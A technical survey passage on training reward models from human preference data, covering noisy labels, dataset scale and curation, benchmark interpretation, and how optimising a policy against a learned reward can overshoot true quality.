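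Flipped labels can either worsen or improve calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A reward model that is well calibrated to labels with 20% flips would give a probability of 0.74 to a response that 90% of people prefer. But Shen and colleagues found that calibration error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30% of UltraFeedback's labels. Probably the model trained on the original labels was overconfident, and the flips shrank its predictions towards the right level. They also point out that a predictor that always gives the average of the labels, here 0.5, has no calibration error but can't rank responses.

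Flipped labels can also make a reward model more dependent on superficial features. In Wu's DeBERTa models, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Random flips weaken the evidence about quality without adding a preference for length, so any tendency the network has to score long responses highly has more influence on how it ranks responses.

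### Corrections that need the flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss so that random flips cancel on average. Write $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for the ordinary loss, where $\Delta$ is again the labelled winner's score minus the loser's. The corrected loss is

$$\ell_c(\Delta) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

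If the rater's real choice has the gap $\Delta$, the recorded label has the same gap with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the gap $-\Delta$ with probability $\varepsilon$. On average, the terms in $\ell(-\Delta)$ cancel:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_c(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_c(-\Delta) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(\Delta) = \ell(\Delta).$$

Chowdhury and colleagues developed this for direct preference optimisation and say it extends to reward models. For policies that are linear in $d$ known features before normalisation, they prove that the error is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. If 20% of labels are flipped, this bound is 1.67 times the bound for clean labels, and matching the clean bound takes 2.8 times as many labels, the same multiple as for close pairs above. If 40% are flipped, it takes 25 times as many. The proof assumes the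 flip rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

The correction makes infinite gaps more likely. Since $\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) + \Delta$, the corrected loss equals $\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\Delta/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which falls without limit as the gap grows. For a pair with many labels, the fitted probability is $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $q$ is the observed share. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, any share of 80% or more gives an infinite gap. Even if the true preference probability is 0.9, ten labels, each flipped with probability 0.2, reach that share about half the time, so the developer still needs a penalty or early stopping.

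A noise-aware likelihood avoids part of this problem. Its loss, $-\log\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)\big)$, is exact for labels with a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues call it biased because its average differs from the clean loss, but with enough labels its minimum is at the true gap. The loss also stays between $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ and $-\log\varepsilon$, so no single label can dominate.

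Label smoothing is a simpler method that replaces each label with a mixture of itself and its opposite, which gives the loss $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)$. On average, this has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time with probability $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example, flips reduced a preference of 0.9 to 0.74. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ reduces it further to 0.64, and the gap shrinks from 1.05 to 0.59. Smoothing therefore makes the scale worse, but it can still help because it keeps gaps finite. With the same $\varepsilon$, a pair with one label gets a gap of at most 1.39.

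For each loss, the table shows how strongly one label pushes the gap in the label's direction during training, again with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A negative push narrows the gap.

| Current scores | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Noise-aware likelihood | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the label by 4 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Contradict the label by 4 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

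Labels that strongly contradict the current scores have almost no effect under the noise-aware likelihood. The corrected loss gives every label a larger effect and depends on the flipped labels cancelling out over many comparisons.

None of these losses removes a systematic error. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated rewards that are weighted sums of features and flipped preference labels at rates from 10% to 40%. The flips were random in one design and depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference in the other. The table gives the relative error in the fitted weights and their angle from the true weights in radians.

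| Training | Random flips: relative error | Random flips: angle | Feature-dependent flips: relative error | Feature-dependent flips: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Corrected loss | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |

The corrected loss restored some of the scale but left the angle unchanged. With random flips, the angle arises because the labels carry less information, so more data would reduce it. When flips depend on the features, part of the angle is a bias that more data would not remove.

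### Judging labels one at a time

Developers can instead try to find the wrong labels. The simplest method is to train a model and drop the labels that contradict its predictions. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, object that dropping a flipped label wastes information that reversing it would recover. Their method measures how far each label's current score gap is above or below the average, relative to the spread of the gaps. It uses the result to weigh whether the label is right, the label is reversed, or the two responses are tied, and then mixes the corresponding losses. Training starts with ordinary direct preference optimisation because early gaps are unreliable.

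Luo and colleagues give each label a reliability weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means the label is trusted, one half means it is ignored and 0 means it is reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. Their guarantee requires the first fit to point in roughly the right direction, and they note that label flips that depend on the features can break this condition. The data alone could not correct a first fit that points the wrong way, because reversing every label and replacing every weight $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the fit unchanged.

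*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. A pair with an estimate of one half has no effect on training, and one with a higher estimate can train the model toward the opposite of its label. This method could handle errors that depend on visible features, but Luo and colleagues point out that the method is consistent only if its model of the flip probability is correct.

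Luo and colleagues compared several methods by using each to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with some labels flipped at random. They used a reward model to compare each trained model with the same Qwen model trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
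|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimisation | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Corrected loss, true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Label smoothing, true flip rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Cho and colleagues' method | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing did worse than no correction. But *CompassDPO* (2026) found that on safety data, both smoothing and the corrected loss slowed the decline, although results still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates. Smoothing's benefit as a regulariser therefore seems to depend on the dataset and training settings.

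Finding flipped labels was probably not the main reason the last two methods did well. Both also beat ordinary training on data with no deliberately flipped labels, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%. Cho and colleagues' method gave flipped pairs no more than their proportional share of corrections. The reliability weights were more selective but flagged only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of the labels they flagged were not flips. Some of the gain may come from reducing the effect of errors already in UltraFeedback, or from milder training on pairs that are difficult for the model.

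### When filtering removes legitimate judgements

A single label gives little evidence of whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that even if the developer knows the true gap $\Delta$, and flipped and correct labels are equally likely, the best possible test is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$. This error rate is 27% at a gap of 1 and 1% at a gap of 4.6. Identifying every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires gaps of order $\log n$, and $\log n$ is about 12 for HH-RLHF.

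A label that contradicts the majority can be a slip by someone in the majority or the honest choice of someone in the minority. Slips make up $\varepsilon p$ of all labels on the pair, and honest minority choices make up $(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)$. The table shows what fraction of the contrary labels are slips.

| Share of people who prefer A | With 5% flips | With 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 27% |
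| 75% | 14% | 43% |
| 90% | 32% | 69% |
| 99% | 84% | 96% |

Filtering by disagreement is reasonable when nearly everyone would give the same answer, such as on whether a statement is factually wrong or a program works. But when a quarter of people honestly prefer the other response, most of the labels that filtering removes are legitimate. Filtering also inflates the score gap. If 73 of 100 people choose A and the developer drops the other 27 labels, all the remaining labels favor A, and the best-fitting gap rises from about 1 to infinity.

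Filtering does more damage when the minority labels come from a consistent group. If a developer filtered the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF with a reward model trained on helpfulness, many of the labels removed would be correct judgements of harmlessness. Filtering can also strengthen a bias. If the reward model already favours long responses, its predictions will contradict labels that favour short ones, and dropping those labels leaves data in which the longer response is preferred even more often.

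### What repeated labels can and cannot settle

Taking the majority of several labels on the same pair reduces errors when everyone agrees about the pair. If 20% of labels are flips, the majority of three labels is wrong 10% of the time and the majority of five 6%. Developers should still keep the individual labels, because majority votes exaggerate the preference when people disagree. If the true probability of preferring A is 0.73 and no labels are flipped, the majority of three favours A 82% of the time, so training on majority votes would raise the learned reward gap from 1 to about 1.5. Majority votes also discard the minority's judgements, as filtering does.

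When different people label the same comparison, slips and differences of opinion both lower agreement, so their labels alone don't show which is the cause. Asking the same person again, after enough time to forget the first answer, gives a better estimate of how inconsistent individuals are. If people mostly repeat their own answers but clearly disagree with each other, that suggests they have different standards. Neither method reveals a bias that everyone shares, such as a preference for longer responses. To detect that preference, the developer has to vary length while keeping quality the same, or compare the labels with a judgement that length does not influence.

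## Do larger preference datasets make better neural reward models?

When developers can't remove every wrong label from a neural reward model's training data, adding more data to outweigh the errors works only in some cases. In the largest studies, more comparisons improved reward models' performance on questions with correct answers but not their agreement with people's tastes, and millions of unchecked pairs added almost nothing. A reward model trained on about 7,000 carefully labelled pairs led the field's main benchmark in October 2024.

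### Coverage depends on features

A neural reward model calculates each score from a language model's features, so it can score a response that nobody has compared with another. The quality of that score depends on whether the training pairs differed in the features that matter for it.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of Python programs, and in each pair one program runs and the other crashes. If some feature responds to working code, training gives it a positive weight, and working JavaScript programs also get a higher reward, even though they appear in no comparison. But if every program that runs also contains comments, the data doesn't distinguish the two features, and training may give the weight to the comments feature instead. A million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity degree measures this kind of weakness.

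Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested how well preferences carry over between subjects. They took pairs of answers to the same question on public forums, treated the answer with more net votes as preferred, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. They also trained another on the mathematics board of StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The table gives accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena, on answers that researchers could check, and on two general benchmarks.

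| Training data | Human votes | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |

Reward models trained only on mathematics answers did about as well as those trained on answers from every subject, even at predicting votes on everyday requests. With the same number of pairs, models trained on Reddit and Quora data did worse on every test than those trained on StackExchange data, probably because votes on Reddit and Quora depend less on whether an answer is correct.

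### What theory guarantees for neural networks

Sun, Shen and Ton prove that a neural reward model can approach the true reward as comparisons accumulate. Their theorem treats the language model's $d$ features as fixed and assumes that the true reward depends only on them. It has four further conditions:

- The true reward is a smooth function of the features, with a number $\nu$ that measures how smooth.
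- Few of the compared pairs are close to unanimous. The share of pairs in which one response wins with probability below $t$ is at most proportional to $t^\tau$, for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1.
- The network grows deeper and wider as the data grow, but most of its weights are zero and none exceeds 1 in size.
- Training comes close to the lowest loss that the network could reach.

The average mismatch between true and predicted preferences is then, apart from constants, the network's depth and logarithms, at most of order

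$$n^{-\frac{(1+\tau)\nu}{(1+\tau)\nu + d}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The mismatch is a KL divergence with a cap on each term, because otherwise a single prediction of zero could make it infinite. The error in a score gap is roughly the square root of this mismatch, divided by the slope of the logistic curve. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

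The exponent makes the bound on the gap error shrink slowly as comparisons are added. With $\nu = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, halving the bound takes 8 times as many comparisons if there are two features, and 128 times as many if there are ten. For 4,096 features, the multiple has more than 600 digits. In the classical setting, the multiple is four, because the developer knows the form of the reward and estimates only its weights.

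Reward models still learn useful scores from a few thousand pairs, presumably because pretraining arranges the features so that the reward is a much simpler function of them than the theorem allows for. In the four-dataset test by Pukdee and colleagues, a linear reward on fixed features reached 82% accuracy with 10,000 pairs. The theorem shows that neural reward models can converge, but it doesn't explain why so little data is enough. It also covers only pairs from the same source as the training data, so the scores of very different responses could remain wrong.

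Sun and colleagues also varied the number of simulated labels from 5,000 to 40,000. With fairly noisy labels, their simple classifiers selected better responses than Bradley-Terry networks at every dataset size, and improved more steadily as the number of labels grew.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. They measured the models' Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets.

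| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot errors or irrelevance in a well-written response | Loss fell in all three models |
| Objective | Prefer the correct answer in code, mathematics, knowledge or instruction following | No useful gains at 1.5 billion parameters; mixed at 7 billion; loss fell throughout at 72 billion |
| Subjective | Agree with the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No lasting improvement in any model |

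Where the loss fell, it followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data multiplied the loss by the same factor. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on simple programming and instruction following, but its loss rose on harder programming and science questions. More data were therefore useful only if the network could represent what separated right answers from wrong ones. (A rising loss need not mean worse ranking, since overconfident gaps also raise it.)

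The researchers suggest that style explains why the subjective tests showed no gains. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs where voters chose the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs where they chose the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, while accuracy on the longer-answer pairs hardly changed. As the reward model relied less on length, it could have agreed less often with judges who favour long answers.

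Style is only part of the explanation. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model usually beat the 7-billion-parameter one on these tests, but more training pairs still did not improve results. One of the three subjective tests used expert labels that the adjustment barely affected, and more data did not help there either. Wang, Lin and colleagues do not determine the cause.

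The number of preference pairs needed also depended on how the reward was used. When the 72-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 256 responses, results on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses, peaked after 0.6 million pairs. Results on Arena Hard, a similar test with harder prompts and instructions to value concise answers, kept improving until 10 million. Scores on direct tests of the reward model's preferences levelled off at around 3 million.

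The forum data were most useful as preparation for training on a smaller dataset. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three preference datasets, starting either from the ordinary language model or from the one already trained on forum votes. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the ordinary model first, then the figure for the forum-trained model.

| Preference pairs | RM-Bench mathematics | Harmlessness | Best-of-64 on Arena Hard |
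|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 70.7 / 76.0 | 72.7 / 74.0 | 65.9 / 70.3 |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 72.1 / 75.7 | 69.7 / 70.9 | 67.9 / 72.1 |
| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 76.6 / 80.4 | 62.9 / 63.8 | 72.4 / 74.6 |

With the forum start, 7,000 pairs did almost as well on mathematics as 800,000 pairs did without it. The largest dataset was also about ten points worse on harmlessness than the smallest. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the datasets also differ in content and labelling, but they do show that a dataset 100 times larger isn't necessarily better for every purpose.

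### Forty million pairs, with and without checking

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs from public sources and checked them in two stages. In the first, people labelled a small set using search engines, code execution and advice from language models. The researchers trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. Language models then labelled these similar pairs, using the human labels as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

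The second stage was automated. The researchers provisionally accepted a label if it matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage; otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The researchers also checked the labels with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. This left 26 million pairs, which they used to train reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

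In an earlier version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model, while adding more checked pairs kept improving results. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the total, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

In smaller experiments on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, human labels raised the score by 0.4 points when labellers saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also saw guidance for that particular pair, and by 3.2 when they could use the full set of tools. Each condition used different pairs, and the researchers had found that results from such subsets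 could differ by up to 0.6 points anyway, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance.

Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded pairs were evidently useful comparisons with the wrong label. However, the second stage favours labels that existing models agree with, so it could remove legitimate minority judgements, and the benchmarks would probably not reveal the loss.

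### Seven thousand careful comparisons

The top-ranked reward model in October 2024 was trained on far less data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators which response in each pair was better and by how much. They kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed widely and the 22% where they averaged out to no preference. That left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise was automatic, because dropping disagreements raises agreement.

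A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on this dataset and on ratings of the same responses scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. Other models later scored higher, and newer benchmarks revealed weaknesses that RewardBench had not. The table uses results from Liu and colleagues (2025).

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
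|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HelpSteer2-Preference | 70 billion | 93.9 | 71.6 |
| Best earlier open model | 70 billion | 95.1 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest | 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 26 million pairs | 8 billion | 96.4 | 85.8 |

The number of preference pairs rose more than 3,000-fold between the first and last rows. RewardBench accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, but the average over all seven benchmarks rose by 14. A small, carefully prepared dataset was enough to do well on one benchmark when the underlying language model was strong, but doing well on a wider range of tests took more data, which still needed checking.

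### Comparisons or ratings?

HelpSteer2-Preference also allowed the first comparison of Bradley-Terry training with regression on matched data. In regression, the reward model learns to predict the rating that annotators gave each response on its own. Earlier studies used different responses for the two methods or converted ratings into preferences. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators both rated and compared the same responses, and all the reward models started from the same language model.

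| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, requiring larger gaps for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, giving stronger preferences more weight | 92.7 |
| The same weighting, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair in which one response is "much better" counts three times as much as one in which it is "slightly better". With this weighting, Bradley-Terry training came within 0.3 points of regression, a difference smaller than the sampling error of about half a point on RewardBench's 2,985 test pairs. The score of 94.1 came from extrapolating the weights of the model in the last row a little further in the direction that training had moved them.

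Ratings and comparisons also carry different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may be why combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

### Pairs that look different have more influence

The size of a training step depends on more than how wrong the reward model is. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $u$ be the weights of the final layer, so that the score gap is $\Delta = u^\top(h_w - h_l)$. The gradient for those weights has length

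$$\|\nabla_u L\| = \big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\|h_w - h_l\|.$$

The first factor is the probability the model gave the label, since less expected labels produce larger updates. The second is the distance between the two responses' features. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that this distance distorts training.

A response that refuses a harmful request and one that complies could easily be ten times as far apart in features as two programs that differ by one logical error. If the reward model gives both pairs the same reward gap, the first pair's gradient is ten times as long. One training step also changes the first pair's gap by 100 times as much, because the feature distance scales both the weight update and the gap calculated from the weights. The gap between the programs barely changes, even if the reward model ranks them wrongly.

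For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove only that the gradient has an upper limit, which grows with distance, and they assume that changes in the weights affect responses with similar features similarly. In their measurements, though, the gradients themselves grew steadily with distance among pairs with nearly the same score gap. In RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

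This wouldn't be a flaw if the true reward were linear in fixed features, because a pair with a larger difference in features would carry more information about the weights, and maximum likelihood would correctly use it. It becomes a problem when the network can't fit every pair or training stops early, because pairs whose two items look very different then have the most influence on the learned reward.

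The remedy, called NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by that pair's own distance. Xie and colleagues tested it on models with 2 and 3 billion parameters and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. They report consistent improvements, with gains of over 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category. Because the method gives more weight to pairs with similar features, it amplifies the effect of any wrong labels on those pairs. They argue that such pairs are informative in well-curated data, but the pairs may be less informative where raters were guessing.

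### Hidden states that grow too long

The loss can also encourage extreme scores. Apart from a constant, the score is the length of $u$ times the length of the hidden state (the vector of features that enters the final layer) times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For example, if $u$ has length 1 and two hidden states of lengths 2 and 20 point in the same direction, at 60 degrees to $u$, their scores are 1 and 10. Training can therefore widen the gap between two scores by making a hidden state longer, without the model learning any new difference between the responses.

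Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, identify excessive spread in these lengths as the main reason reward models fail on new data. They distinguish four cases, pairing familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. A developer who tests only on familiar prompts and models could miss the problem.

Their remedy is a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero. Unlike the pairwise penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues, it lets different pairs have different average rewards. It still allows extreme gaps between rewards, so the evidence that it reduces their spread comes from experiments.

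Hong and colleagues report that the penalty beat the baseline methods in all four cases and raised accuracy by more than 5% on complex tasks in RM-Bench. After reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40% shorter and the win rate was 7% higher. The shorter responses suggest that the policy was gaining less reward from length alone.

It isn't clear how widely changes to the loss help. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested the pairwise penalty at several strengths and left it out of the final recipe. Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The version with the original loss had the highest average benchmark score, although the best version with a modified loss came within 0.2 points. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

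### What benchmark accuracy shows

High accuracy on a benchmark is much harder to interpret than low accuracy, which is a clear warning because a reward model that often ranks ordinary pairs wrongly is unlikely to train a good policy.

Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. RewardBench scores were broadly related to scores on the other benchmarks, but as they rose from about 80 to above 90, the other scores could rise, fall or stay the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard provided much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

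Average accuracy can also hide a reward model's reliance on style. In RM-Bench's hard condition, the worse response has the more attractive style. The best earlier open model scored 92% when style favoured the better response, but 54% in the hard condition. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters fell from 89% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A policy trained on such a reward could gain more reward by improving its style than by correcting its mistakes.

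*reWordBench* (2025) found that reward model accuracy drops when researchers transform the test inputs, for example by rewording them. Penalizing inconsistent scores made a reward model more robust, and a language model judge preferred the responses that this reward model helped produce. The exception was safety, which the training data didn't explicitly cover. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a reward model could achieve it by giving every response the same score.

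Rare errors are easy to miss in a test of random pairs. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly, except that it gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of responses. Its accuracy on random pairs is 98%. But in best-of-100 sampling, the 100 responses include at least one from that worst 1% 63% of the time, and the reward model then selects one of them.

Some newer benchmarks, such as RewardBench v2, therefore test whether the reward model can pick the best of several responses, which is closer to how developers use reward models. But the responses in a fixed benchmark still come from language models other than the policy the developer is about to train.

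## What happens when a system is optimised against the learned reward?

Optimising a policy against a reward model favours responses with high scores, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. True quality usually rises with the score at first, but overoptimisation begins when further gains in the score lower it. How far a developer can optimise the policy before that happens depends largely on whether the preference data includes comparisons of responses like those the optimised policy produces.

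### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same variance. Over all responses, the errors cancel. But a response that scores 3 is on average only 1.5 better than a typical one, because choosing high scores also selects for lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for a score of $s$:

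$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward} \mid \text{score} = s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

This is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It makes the score too high, but a higher score still means a better response on average, so this effect can't explain a fall in true reward.

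The true reward falls only if the learned reward's errors get worse among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but nearly all the compared answers have fewer than 300 words. A reward model that always favours longer answers will agree with most of the labels. A policy trained on it will keep lengthening its answers well past 300 words, even though people prefer shorter ones at that point.

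Policy coverage is how well the compared responses represent those that a particular policy produces. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the compared responses and $\pi$ the policy. One measure of coverage is the largest ratio between their probabilities, $C = \max_{x,y} \pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, where a low value means good coverage. If $e(x,y)$ is the error in a score, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e(x,y)^2\big] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e(x,y)^2\big].$$

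For best-of-N, $C$ is at most N if the compared responses came from the same policy as the N draws, because a response can be chosen only if it is among those draws. With N = 100, a typical error of 0.1 could therefore grow to as much as 1 among the chosen responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-N loses at least $0.17\sqrt{N}$ times the typical error, compared with the best policy, which proves that this square-root growth can occur. With an error of 0.1, the loss is at least 0.17 at N = 100 and 0.53 at N = 1,000. A low average error on the data can't rule out these worst cases.

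### How one label can mislead a policy

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the policy fails even though the estimation error on the compared pairs becomes tiny. The example has four responses with known features, and the true weights on the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between A and B, and the other is between B and C. The table shows what happens when $n$ is large and the one label on B and C favours B.

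| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| B | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | just below 0.1 |

The comparisons of A with B determine the weight on the second feature, because they differ only in that feature. All the evidence about the first feature comes from the single label on B and C. People prefer C, but with a true reward gap of 1 they choose B 27% of the time. If the label favours B, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the limit on the weight vector's length allows. A then has the highest score, and a policy that chooses it gets a true reward of −0.9 instead of the 0.1 it would get from D.

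Averaged over both possible labels, the loss is about 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B do not reduce it. With 10,000 comparisons, the average squared gap error over the training comparisons is only about 0.001, so a test on more pairs of the same kind would show almost no error.

Pessimism means judging a response by a low estimate of its reward. Zhu and colleagues subtract an uncertainty term from the learned score:

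$$\hat\theta^\top (f - v) \;-\; c\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(f - v)\big\|.$$

Here $f$ is the response's feature vector, $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, $v$ is the feature vector of a baseline, and $c$ is the size of the range of weights that are plausible given the data. The matrix $\Sigma$, as in the bound for linear rewards, records how the features differed in the compared pairs. The term is large for responses that differ from the baseline in ways that were rare among the compared pairs.

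In the example, the baseline is $v = 0$, which matches C. The first weight could be almost anything within the limit, so A and B receive very low pessimistic scores. D has a narrow range because many comparisons tested the second feature. With a range of two standard errors, D usually has the highest pessimistic score after a few thousand comparisons. Before that, the method may choose C, for a loss of only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

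The choice of baseline matters a lot, however. Comparisons reveal only differences, so the method has to measure uncertainty relative to a baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which in their example would be B's. The pessimistic method would then choose A whichever way the single label went, because the data show that A is slightly better than B but show almost nothing about how B compares with D. One label can't establish whether A and B are better than C and D, so the developer has to supply a baseline that is known to be acceptable.

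For language models, the reference policy is the natural starting point. Zhu and colleagues say that developers may not be able to apply their algorithm directly to a neural reward model, and they see the usual KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical form of pessimism. But this penalty discourages all unfamiliar responses equally, whether or not the comparisons determine their scores.

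### What each method needs the data to cover

Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation start from the same comparisons, but only reinforcement learning samples new responses during training. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this difference changes how much the data must cover, assuming that the compared responses came from the reference policy.

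| Method | Policies that the compared responses must cover |
|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation on fixed data | Every possible policy |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and bounded rewards | Every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference |
| Pessimistic methods | One good policy |

To cover every policy, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so $C$ must be at least $10^{500}$. The bound on the loss is proportional to $C$, so it is too large to be useful for a real language model.

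The problem resembles the earlier one with IPO, where the loss did not constrain the probability of a response that was never compared. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half and never produces C. The best policy gives the same probabilities, but a policy with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has exactly the same loss. Song and colleagues prove that direct preference optimisation can fail in this way even if it learns the rewards of A and B almost perfectly, whereas earlier counterexamples needed large errors. They prove a similar result for IPO. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite in this example, but with a real language model, which gives every response some probability, it would be large and finite.

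With reinforcement learning, a policy that begins to produce C will also produce it in the new samples, where the KL penalty discourages it. If every learned reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the trained policy can't exceed $2R/\beta$. Song and colleagues need the rewards to be bounded because a reward model that gave C an unlimited score would overcome the penalty. Developers can enforce this limit by clipping or normalising the scores.

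The guarantee is still weak at ordinary settings. If rewards lie between −5 and 5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 100. But raising the probability of a single response from one in a billion to one half takes a KL divergence of only 9.7. If the reward model badly overrates that response, the penalty may not prevent the policy from producing it half the time. For this reason, Song and colleagues suspect that a KL penalty can't match the pessimistic methods, which need the data to cover only one good policy.

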